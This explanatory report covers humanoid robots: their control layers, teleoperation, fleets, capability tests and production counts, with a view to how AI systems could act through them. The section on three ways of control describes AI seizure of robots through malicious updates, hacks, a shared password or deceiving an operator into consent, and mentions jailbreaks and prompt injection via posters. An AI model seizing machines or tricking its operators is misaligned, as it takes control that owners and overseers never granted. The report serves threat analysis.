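# Humanoid robots as a means for AI systems to act in the physical world: purpose, lifespan, tracking and decommissioning

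## What a humanoid robot is and who or what controls it

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, with arms, a torso, and either legs or a wheeled base. This shape lets it use stairs, door handles, dishwashers and shelves designed for people, without anyone rebuilding a house or factory. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from SMARTmania, reports that NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg.

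Older robots mostly repeat fixed programs, while the new humanoids run on learned software that a maker can replace over a network. AI models in a data centre direct some of them. An AI system that directed many such machines could lift, carry and operate things without a person's help. How far that is possible depends on who or what controls a humanoid at a given moment, which may be the robot's own software, its owner, an employee of the maker wearing a headset, or a separate AI model.

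Humanoid robots are a form of embodied AI, meaning an AI system that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. The term also covers self-driving cars and drones. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as combining the physical body of machines such as factory arms, which have little autonomy or capacity to reason, with the reasoning ability of software such as chatbots, which have no body. They concede that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics. The robot-safety researchers Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson prefer the name "physical AI" and exclude AI systems that act through human intermediaries, such as a chatbot that persuades a person to move a box.

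The main makers in the United States include Figure, Tesla (whose robot is Optimus), Apptronik (Apollo) and 1X, which has Norwegian roots and a factory in California. Boston Dynamics also makes humanoids, though its best-known robot, Spot, has four legs. Unitree, AgiBot, Fourier and XPENG are Chinese makers. Google DeepMind and Nvidia supply models that run other companies' robots.

### From an instruction to the motors

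*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Google DeepMind's model steers Apptronik's Apollo 2 to a table, where the robot picks up a watering can, and then to a set of shelves, where it puts the can in a green bin.

Microphones pick up a spoken instruction, and software turns it into text. Cameras capture the scene. NEO has four microphones and a set of fish-eye cameras, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Figure's latest humanoid also has cameras in its palms, for when a box blocks the view from its head, and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. Sensors in the joints measure the position of every limb.

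A planning model takes the words and the pictures and breaks the job into steps, such as walking to the table, grasping the box, walking to the shelf and setting the box down. It also has to judge when one step is over and the next can begin. If it gets this wrong, the robot may start walking before its hands have closed on the box. Google's planning model is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that in tests the model sorted video frames into five bands of task progress with 57.4% accuracy. It did better at finding the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

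Each step then goes to a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write the result as a policy

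$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ is the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ the instruction and $q_t$ the state of the robot's joints. The output $A_t$ is a "chunk" of the next $H$ movements. Chunks compensate for the slowness of large models. A model that produces an answer only a few times a second can still move the robot smoothly if each answer covers many movements and the computer works out the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The widely used model $\pi_0$ produces 50 movements at a time, which is one second of motion at its top control rate of 50 per second. However, chunks also make the robot slower to react. If the box slips early in a chunk, the robot may finish a movement that no longer fits the scene.

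Most VLAs use only their current input and keep no record of earlier input. An hour-long plan therefore has to be held in the planning model or in added memory, although training can give a VLA lasting behavioural tendencies.

On a factory arm the chain could nearly end here, because the arm stands bolted to the floor. A humanoid that picks up a box shifts its own centre of mass and can fall over. So another layer sits underneath. The clearest description comes from Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which divides the chain into three:

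- System 2 interprets the scene and the language and puts behaviours in order.
- System 1 turns all the sensor readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second.
- System 0 keeps the balance and sends commands to the motors, 1,000 times a second.

Figure says System 0 is a small network of 10 million parameters, trained in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. These are the company's claims about its own product. Kadam and Parsa find layered control in much of the research on humanoids, alongside a rival design in which one model turns language directly into joint movements.

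### What runs on the robot and what runs elsewhere

The balance controller has to be on the robot because, at 1,000 commands a second, it has only one millisecond for each. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia study, assumes a base delay of 2.5 milliseconds for the newest Wi-Fi and 10 for a 5G mobile connection, not counting computing time. A remote controller would always be responding to an earlier stage of a stumble.

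Higher-level control can run on the robot or on outside computers, and the sources differ on which is typical. 1X (2026), in a press release on its new factory, says that an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer inside each NEO handles perception, reasoning and decisions without heavy use of the cloud. Jiang and colleagues likewise cite Figure's earlier Helix model as one that runs on the robot. Published research mostly relies on larger computers. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every vision-language-action model whose developers name the hardware runs on a desktop or data-centre graphics processor or on cloud chips, and small robot-sized computers appear only as the lesser part of a split system. Both accounts can be true, since makers optimise for a product and researchers use whatever is in the lab, but the makers' claim is less well documented.

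Remote servers are attractive because large AI models run slowly, or not at all, on a robot's onboard computer. The Nvidia team estimates that a Jetson Thor, one such computer, can run $\pi_0$, with 2.7 billion parameters, 19 times a second. It can run a 16.7-billion-parameter version about twice a second, and an 81-billion version does not fit on it, though a single data-centre chip can run that version nearly 10 times a second. The estimates come from a mathematical model of the hardware, and where the team compared it with a real system, the real one reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. This error probably doesn't change which hardware is faster. In the estimates, even a consumer graphics card reached over Wi-Fi is faster than the onboard computer, except when the connection is bad, for example on a 4G link or with a distant data centre.

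*FRoM-W1*, a research system from January 2026, is an example of a split system that makes Unitree's H1 and G1 humanoids follow instructions in everyday language. *FRoM-W1* (2026) describes a workstation with two large graphics cards that turns the words into a motion and sends it wirelessly to a modest computer inside the H1, which runs the control policy that carries out the motion.

Whether each part keeps working when the network is lost depends on where it is located. The last column of this table is inferred from the designs, not from tests.

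| Arrangement | Example | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the robot | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which Google built for places without internet | The robot can carry on with its task |
| Planning model remote, movement software on the robot | Gemini Robotics ER 2 directing Boston Dynamics' Spot | The current step may finish, and no new step arrives |
| Motion model remote, balance on the robot | *FRoM-W1* on a Unitree H1 | The robot can stay upright but soon runs out of movements |
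| A person steering from elsewhere | NEO in a remote session | Steering stops, and the rest depends on what the maker programmed |

Engineers can make a robot less sensitive to delays in its connection to a remote model. Kadam and Parsa describe a navigation system that combines a large remote model with a small adapter on the robot and tolerates delays of up to six seconds. Control by a remote human operator can also fail. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected, though the cause seems to be unconfirmed.

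### Teleoperation, remote updates and fleets

Teleoperation is control of a robot by a person at a distance, and it is an advertised feature of NEO. SMARTmania explains that when the owner wants a chore the robot has not learned, the owner books a session with a 1X employee and gives that person access by voice or phone. The employee wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a person is steering. Owners can also steer the robot this way, from anywhere in the world. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, Unitree also tells customers to expect teleoperation for most tasks.

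Teleoperation blurs the meaning of "autonomy", the share of a task that a robot completes without a person steering, correcting or rescuing it. When a video shows a robot folding shirts well, the skill may be the model's or a remote operator's. Recordings of teleoperated sessions also become training data for the robot's software, so a robot that a person steers through a chore this month may do it alone after a later update.

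A remote update is a change to a robot's software sent over a network. DroneXL (2025) reports that NEO's Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G links are used for both remote operation and remote updates. If a robot's movements come from a learned model, an update can replace that model and change everything the robot does in response to a given scene, without changing how the robot looks. Alt and colleagues note that permanent connections to robots are a security risk, but that without them a maker that finds a fault may have to send someone to every warehouse, hospital and home where its robots are used.

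Updates are also a large part of why the term "fleet" is useful. A fleet is a set of robots that share software, an update channel or an operator, so someone can change or command them together. The operator is the person or organisation that decides what a robot is used for day to day, and may be neither its owner nor its maker. Robots can share one of these things without sharing the others. Two NEOs in different households have different operators but the same update channel. A warehouse might run humanoids from three makers under one operator. Robots from rival makers could run the same Google model, and according to Parada the on-device version adapts to a new two-armed body from fewer than 200 examples in most cases. A single robot can therefore belong to several fleets at once, so a count of the robots one party could command has to state whether that party controls their software,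 their update channel or their day-to-day use.

### Three ways an AI system could control a robot

"An AI controls the robot" can describe three quite different situations, and they call for different evidence and different safeguards.

With **built-in control**, the AI system is the robot's own software, as with Helix 02 on a Figure robot. Whatever the model learned in training, including anything its developers did not intend, directly shapes how the robot moves. The maker installs the same model in many robots, so one flaw can appear in all of them. However, copies of the model in separate homes have no common plan unless something connects them.

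In **delegated control**, a separate AI model uses the robot as a tool, much as a chatbot might use a calculator or a web browser. According to Hansen and Xu, developers using Gemini Robotics ER 2 declare the robot's controls as functions that the model can call, then stream video and sound to the model. In their demonstration, the model has Spot fetch a snack by calling its functions for walking and moving its arm. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a similar system on a Unitree G1. A general-purpose model requests an action, such as walking a certain distance or turning by a certain angle. An adapter checks the request against that robot's limits, then a motion planner and a balance controller carry it out.

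In these systems, the interface limits what the model can make the robot do. A model that can only send commands like "forward two metres" cannot command a punch. But one model may control many robots. Google advertises the same model for coordinating several robots of different types, and an operator could give it control of a whole fleet without anyone breaking a rule. Hansen and Xu also tested the model with a human teleoperator in place of the VLA, so that the AI planned the steps and a person made the robot perform them.

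**Seized control** means that an AI system takes command of robots without having been given it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes three ways this could happen: a malicious software update, a hack of an individual machine, or an attack on many robots at once through a weakness they share. In its scenarios, the attacker may be a state or criminal group using AI, or an AI agent acting on its own. The paper argues that such a seizure could happen if AI reaches roughly human-level generality while capable robots are widespread, but it cites no case in which one has.

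Some of the weaknesses an AI system would need to take control of a robot do exist. Perlo and colleagues point to research in which people persuaded the language models inside commercial robots to ignore their safety rules. Alt and colleagues mention trials in which real robots followed text on a poster or a bag, seen through their cameras, as an instruction. Humans carried out these attacks, so the experiments don't show whether an AI system would find or use the same weaknesses.

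Delegated control differs from seized control because it has been permitted, though the technical route may be identical. Suppose a firm gives a model control of ten robots in one warehouse, and the model discovers that the same password gives access to the robots in the warehouse next door. The firm has delegated control of the ten, but if the model uses the password next door, it seizes control of the others. Permission can also be unclear. If a maker's update lets its cloud model steer robots that families have already bought, the maker would probably call that a feature, but some of the families would disagree. The sensible test is whether the operator agreed. This test is harder to apply if an AI system deceives the operator into agreeing, because the control is then formally delegated but the permission means very little.

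## What humanoid robots can do without a person

A robot can score highly on autonomy, the share of a task it completes without human help, and still depend on people. Suppose a warehouse robot packs boxes alone for 58 minutes of every hour and then jams, and a remote operator spends two minutes freeing it. Its autonomy, measured by time, is about 97%. But if no operator is available during an eight-hour night, the robot stops at its first jam and does only roughly an eighth of its usual work.

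The percentage is incomplete without the time a robot usually runs before it needs a person's help. Needing a rescue once an hour may matter little to an employer, since one operator could in principle look after up to 30 such robots, but it matters a great deal for judging what robots could do if people refused to help them.

Some robots already do paid work with help from remote staff. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company whose models run other firms' robots, reports that a robot from the firm Ultra packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, a person was in charge for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's remote team steps in when the model fails. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, also relies on remote specialists. Adding Weave's recordings to the model's early training cut the specialists'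 interventions by 50%. Ultra and Weave wrote these accounts of their own products and don't describe the robots as humanoids. Humanoids in homes probably do a smaller share of their work unaided, given how much 1X and Unitree rely on teleoperation.

A demonstration video is weak evidence of what a humanoid robot can do without a person, because it rarely shows the failed attempts, the preparation or the person off camera. BusinessGhana reports an air-fryer test in which Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time. After researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task to the model, the rate rose to 95%. A video of one success would look the same at either rate. Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a research team had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control a real Unitree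 G1 humanoid. A single trial of picking something up from a table and dropping it took over an hour, and the model's deliberation took up about 90% of that time. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* questions whether the control Google demonstrated with Apollo 2 would hold up at a useful speed outside curated demos, since Google published success percentages but no independent tests.

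### Walking

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid from Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. The 21.0975 km course had more than ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), and the robot averaged about 25 km/h. The winner of the first such race, a year earlier, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Only six robots finished that race, out of 20 teams according to UNB (2026) or 21 contestants according to Smithsonian Magazine.

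Robots ran in a separate lane from the human runners and had up to 3 hours and 40 minutes to finish. The rules allowed remote control, and most teams used it. China Daily (2026) reports that only about 40% chose autonomous navigation. To favour autonomy, the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2. CGTN (2026) explains that a remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The multiplier raised its time to about 58 minutes, so the official winner was a robot that navigated autonomously.

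The robot was also designed for running. An Honor engineer told PBS that it has legs about 95 cm long, modelled on those of outstanding athletes, and a powerful liquid-cooling system. It did not have to open doors or carry anything during the race, and because it ran in a separate lane, the result is little evidence that it could walk safely in a crowd.

A laboratory test gives a better idea of ordinary balance. In *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026), a Unitree G1 performed sequences of human-like movement, with 25 trials at each of five levels of expressiveness. In 120 of the 125 trials (96%), it finished the whole sequence without falling, triggering a safety shutdown or losing track of the movement beyond recovery. This is a good result for a laboratory, but a household robot that performed dozens of routines a day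 would fail at least once on most days at that rate.

### Language models in charge of a robot

A robot that keeps its balance still needs something to decide where to go and what to do there. Researchers have tried using general-purpose language models for this, and the results have changed quickly.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning part. Their firm, Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with no arms, so that a model could not fail because the robot handled objects badly. The models had to deliver butter in an office, which included finding the packages, working out which bag held the butter and noticing that the recipient had moved. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while three people driving the same robot with the same tools averaged 95%. None of the models noticed that the recipient had moved, though the people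 did every time. One model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove the robot off the edge. Each model had only five runs per task, so a single run changes a task score by 20 percentage points, and all the models tested are now at least a year old.

Anthropic's experiments show how quickly AI models have improved at programming robots. In *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees, eight people in all with little robotics experience, tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to the model Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. Claude could not do the work alone at that time because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, it could do most of the work. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 finished four of the tasks in under 10 minutes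 on average, compared with 181 minutes for the earlier team with Claude and 361 for the team without. A researcher still plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. The model could get the robot behind the ball, but it failed to fetch it because it could not control the push well enough.

The four timed tasks were mainly programming, such as reading the robot's camera and laser sensor and writing software to steer it. They therefore measure how quickly a model can get control of unfamiliar hardware. Using that hardware well is a separate ability, which models have been slower to develop.

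It improved a good deal with GPT-6 Astra. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had Astra choose every movement of a pair of simulated robot arms, with no trained movement model in between. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks, and ran each task 50 times. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of the 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, reached 19.34%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, with the same tools, managed 0.88%. (The comparison somewhat favours the language models, which received written descriptions of the tasks that the specialised models did not.)

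Astra's performance varied widely between tasks. It succeeded 60% of the time at arranging number blocks to make the largest number, where no specialised model exceeded 5%. It scored zero at inserting tubes into a rack, compared with 59.3% for DM0.5. It scored 4% across all the tasks that need precision.

Other researchers report far higher numbers, mostly because they set different tasks or gave the model more help. *VIA* (2026) describes a system that lets ordinary coding agents operate robots, and tests it on six simulated tabletop tasks and five real tasks with mobile robots. Success rose from 38% to 73% to 100% with three successively stronger OpenAI models, the last of which was Astra. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo when it could study recorded demonstrations and write itself notes and reusable code before the test, then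 take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

The team also tested a planning model placed above a vision-language-action model. When Astra only set subgoals and the smaller model carried them out, RoboDojo success was 5.8%, lower than the 15.6% Astra achieved by choosing the movements itself. When Astra reviewed the smaller model's proposed movements four at a time, and could change or reject them, success rose to 25.8%. Combining this review with the study of demonstrations raised it to 54.2%. None of these results used the extra steps. A language model therefore seems to help more by checking movements than by giving instructions, though the checking is slow and expensive.

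Simulation suits a slow model because simulated time stops while the model computes. RoboDojo's normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement per task, and Astra took an average of 55 minutes of computation to use that time. On real robots, time keeps running while the model computes, and Astra usually had an hour per trial. It ran on eight real machines without demonstrations, and a trial counted as a success only when a person judged that the physical result was right.

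| Task | Machine | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | Several | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth | One Franka 3 arm | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug | Three machines | 0 of 11 |
| Navigating and searching | Arm on a wheeled base | 9 of 23 |
| Picking up an object and dropping it elsewhere | Unitree G1 humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Turning, walking to a target and stopping | Unitree G1 humanoid | 3 of 3 |

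The humanoid trials are too few to support strong conclusions. A robot with a true success rate of 60% would succeed in three out of three trials about one time in five. Eleven straight failures with a plug are harder to explain by chance. The G1 also walked and handled objects in separate trials, so the result doesn't show that it could cross a room and then pick something up.

Nobody steered these robots during the tasks, although an operator held an emergency stop throughout. People did help beforehand, by describing each robot's limits and sometimes by writing instructions for particular grasps. One pair of five-fingered hands failed at all three attempts without the written instructions and succeeded at all three with them. A definition of autonomy that counts only help given during a task misses this preparation. The omission is harmless for a robot that packs the same boxes every day,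 because someone prepares it once, but a robot that meets new objects all day may need an expert to prepare it repeatedly.

### Handling objects and the sense of touch

The difference between 17 of 18 for rigid objects and 0 of 11 for plugs is roughly what Rodney Brooks, one of the best-known critics of humanoids, would have expected. Brooks is a roboticist who cofounded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the money now going into training humanoids will not make them dexterous. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, and robots lack comparable sensors in their hands and have no recordings of touch to learn from. Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as catch-all assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

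When a person pushes a plug towards a socket, their hand blocks the view, so they find the holes by feeling which way the plug resists. Video doesn't record this resistance. A teleoperator watching through a headset may not feel it either, so the recording of the session can lack it too. If robots need data on this resistance to learn the task, more video of the same kind won't provide it.

Improving hardware answers only part of the objection. Figure has put touch sensors in its newest humanoid's fingertips, and The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes Google's model controlling a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements on Apollo 2. But a hand that can move 22 joints can't necessarily feel what it touches, and new sensors produce useful training data only after robots have worked with them for a long time.

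*π0.7* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, offers a stronger reply to Brooks's argument. It claims that on a range of dexterous tasks, one general model now performs as well as models trained separately for each. According to The Decoder, these tasks include folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The same model folded T-shirts with 80% success on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. If skills carry over between machines like this, makers need less new data for each robot than Brooks's argument suggests. However, folding cloth takes less precision than inserting a plug, which won't go in if it is two millimetres off. If a sleeve slips, the robot can see this and pick it up again.

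Robots can also use sight in place of some touch. In a flower-arranging test, Astra could not see the mouth of the vase through the camera on the wrist of the arm holding the stem. On a one-armed robot, it dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, it moved the free arm until that wrist's camera showed the vase, then inserted the flower. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulation, but their instructions to the model had recommended it.

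Other failures fit Brooks's account closely. In a simulated mug-hanging test, Astra treated a mug as hung because its handle overlapped a peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. On a real robot hand, finger joints stalled during repeated grasps because the model had no direct reading of the load on them. The only protection was a temperature limit the model had set itself, which the hand reached at 62 °C.

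These cases don't prove Brooks right. Zhang and colleagues note that their own failures could come from missing physical knowledge, poor perception or the interface through which the model gives commands, and that they can't separate these causes with their data. DM0.5 also scored 59.3% at inserting tubes, which shows that a trained model can do fairly precise work, at least in simulation. On the evidence so far, Brooks seems right about jobs that people do by feel, but his claim seems too sweeping if folding laundry counts as dexterity. He still expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's robots nor people.

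### Long tasks in unfamiliar rooms

A robot that rarely fails at one step may still fail at most long jobs. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent and any failure ends the job, then a job of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance. The difference between them would be nearly impossible to see in a short demonstration.

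| Success per step | 100 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 45% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 92% |

A warehouse robot that needs a remote operator's help once an hour may be completing 99% of its steps successfully. If each step takes 36 seconds, the robot attempts 100 steps an hour and fails at one on average. It looks almost fully autonomous with an operator on call, but on its own it would get through an hour without a failure about a third of the time and through an eight-hour shift about once in 3,000 tries.

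Real failures break both assumptions. They aren't independent, since a bad grasp makes the next step more likely to fail, and an awkward object may defeat the robot every time. Many of them also don't end the job. If the robot notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its own failures, the effective success rate per step becomes

$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-r)$$

A robot that is 99% reliable and recovers from nine in ten of its errors does as well as a 99.9% reliable robot that never recovers. Astra has some ability to recover, and its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled when it had ten times as many steps in which to correct itself. But some errors can't be undone. When a cup tipped over in one simulated task, Astra stood it up and went on pouring, but the attempt failed because the spilled liquid was gone.

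A robot also can't fix a problem that it doesn't notice. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested this in a simulated one-bedroom apartment where the clock kept running while Astra decided what to do. Astra controlled an AgiBot G2 robot and received requests such as making breakfast, with no demonstrations. It put milk in the refrigerator, then moved on to carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It pushed an unfamiliar tap handle that needed turning, and the sink overflowed. While watching an egg, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late and the egg was charred. The researchers picked these episodes to illustrate failures, so they don't give a failure rate. The nearest real-world figure is the 9 of 23 for navigating and searching.

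Physical Intelligence says that its π0.7 model shows the first signs of combining skills from different tasks to use kitchen appliances it was not trained on. BusinessGhana reports that the model managed an unfamiliar task when a person talked it through the steps. Such coaching is useful in a product, but it counts as steering under the definition of autonomy. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence presented a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes as an advance. A morning of housework takes many times longer, which suggests that robots are still far from managing one alone.

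### Endurance and repair

Some failures come from hardware faults or safety stops rather than a lack of intelligence. In the real-robot trials with Astra, both attempts to collect flowers with a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled robot with arms, ended when its torso overheated. A Franka arm stopped for safety when its gripper touched the table during cloth folding. A joint collision fault ended two of three plug trials on another arm. Astra could not recover from faults like these. Extra time does not help as it does in simulation, because each new attempt heats the motors further and risks more damage. Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe actions damaged equipment in their own real-robot tests.

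Honor's liquid cooling shows that engineers can push back the heat limit, at least for a 50-minute run. Even so, a photograph in the Associated Press' *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) shows people carrying a robot away on a stretcher after it competed.

A remote operator can guide a gripper out of a jam, but someone has to be on site to lift a fallen robot, cool a motor or replace a finger. A fleet that rarely needs remote help could therefore still depend on people with tools, and increasingly so as parts wear and batteries age.

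No robot in these experiments repaired itself or another robot, and repair requires many of the skills they are worst at. A technician who replaces a joint has to reach into a tight space, undo connectors, line up parts and push plugs in, often by feel. Astra failed all eleven attempts to insert a plug into a socket, which is one of the easier parts of that job. A specialised model trained on one repair might do much better, as DM0.5 did with tubes, but a fleet would need that skill for every part that breaks, including the robots' hands.

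## How many robots there are and how many an AI would need

Humanoids break down and wear out, so the number working at any moment is smaller than the number built. Industry reports use four quantities, often interchangeably. Output is the number of robots a factory finishes, and shipments are the number that leave the maker. Robots in use are performing tasks for someone, while robots in working order could perform tasks if a person or a program started them. An employer cares about robots in use, but the number in working order matters more for an AI system that might command robots. That number includes a robot built for dancing that is kept in a storeroom, if it has a charged battery and a network connection.

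### Counts of robots built, shipped and working

*China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports from Unitree's listing prospectus that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Some of the shipped robots had not yet passed customers' acceptance checks. The research firm Omdia put Unitree's shipments that year at only 4,200, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), so an outside count can evidently miss about a quarter of a large maker's robots.

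The best estimate is that 17,000 to 18,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. The research firm IDC counted about 18,000, according to CGTN. A Chinese report gave 14,400 for China alone, which it put at 84.7% of the world total, implying about 17,000 worldwide. Another research firm, Omdia, gave a lower total of 13,000.

Counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives the lowest, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a somewhat higher count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) has a figure from a Chinese industry alliance. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives the highest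 shipment count, from another industry body, the Committee of 100. Global Times (2026) quotes an official of China's industry ministry on production.

| Counter | What it counts | First half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipped, world | 19,100 | 60,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipped, world | over 22,000 | over 50,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | Shipped, Chinese makers | over 30,000 | none given |
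| Committee of 100 | Shipped, China | over 40,000 | none given |
| Ministry official | Produced, China | over 40,000 | over 100,000 |

A delay between building and shipping can't explain this spread, since only 4% of Unitree's 2025 output had not shipped by the end of the year. The organizations counting robots may disagree about which machines are humanoids or which small makers to include, but the Committee of 100 did not disclose its method. Smart Analytics Global and the Committee of 100 agree that China accounts for about 97% of the world's shipments, though one total is twice the other.

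Some reports confuse the number of robot designs with the number of robots built. For example, *More than half of world's humanoid robots produced by China* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) cites a ministry figure of more than 400 humanoid robot "products" in half a year, which can only be a count of models.

None of these counts shows how many robots are in working order, and figures for robots in use are poor. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working. He says buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats his estimate. It is one executive's guess, but it fits the sales data fairly well. Counterpoint Research finds that entertainment, research and recording training data accounted for over 60% of shipments in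 the first half of 2026, while manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing 5%. Based on its shipment total, about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. Smart Analytics Global says that over 70% went to "industrial and commercial" uses, which could also be true if it counts robots hired out for stage shows as commercial.

### What the makers have built and what they promise

The American makers have announced far more robots than they have built. Targets stand in their own column here.

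| Maker | Reported so far | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 to 9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026 | |
| Unitree | 5,900 to over 7,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 | |
| UBTECH | About 1,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 | 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026 |
| Figure | Over 350 of its Figure 03 robots built by spring 2026 | 12,000 a year |
| 1X | Factory open since April 2026, no output figure | 100,000 by the end of 2027 |
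| Tesla | First production-quality robots in October 2026, no output figure | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 |
| XPENG | Production line ready in September 2026 | Mass production by the end of 2026 |

Tesla's target equals about 1.04 million robots a year. According to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026), Tesla hasn't said how many it makes now, and the figures for its two factories, 1 million a year in California and 10 million in Texas, are planned capacity, not production. The XPENG date in Lambert's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* (2026) is also only a plan.

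Figure's announcement in spring 2026 shows how an hourly production rate can overstate actual output. KultureGeek's *Figure AI produit désormais un robot humanoïde par heure* (2026) reports a rate of one robot an hour and more than 350 robots produced. DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı* says the 350 were delivered and that Figure planned to build 55 that week. A line that finished one robot an hour without stopping would build 168 a week. Figure had shown that it could work at that speed but was not yet sustaining it.

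Some robots leave the factory without going to a customer. 1X sent the first NEOs from its new line to its own laboratory and to home tests. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots to practise tasks for the company, with deliveries to outside firms starting at the end of 2027. These robots still count towards the number an AI system could control, and they will be together on one company's network.

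Orders are weaker evidence of how many robots exist than output is. Agility Robotics, an American maker that listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, has a $300 million order from a related party for 1,000 robots, to be shipped in 2027. Nexithon Technologies found in Agility's filing that the company sold no robots in the first half of 2026, took in $174,362 in revenue and had three robots at its flagship customer.

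### From yearly output to robots in use

Service life is the time for which a robot's body can work with ordinary repair. If factories build $P$ robots a year and each lasts $L$ years, the number in use settles at

$$N = P \times L$$

At a steady 100,000 new robots a year, 200,000 would be in use if each lasted two years, and 500,000 if each lasted five. These are upper limits, because buyers may not put every robot to work.

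If output starts at 100,000 a year and doubles every year, it passes 100 million a year after ten years, because $100{,}000 \times 2^{10} = 102.4$ million. The number in use is then the total output of the last two or five years.

| Years after output reaches 100,000 | Output that year | In use, two-year life | In use, five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 million | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
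| 5 | 3.2 million | 4.8 million | 6.2 million |
| 7 | 12.8 million | 19.2 million | 24.8 million |
| 10 | 102.4 million | 153.6 million | 198.4 million |

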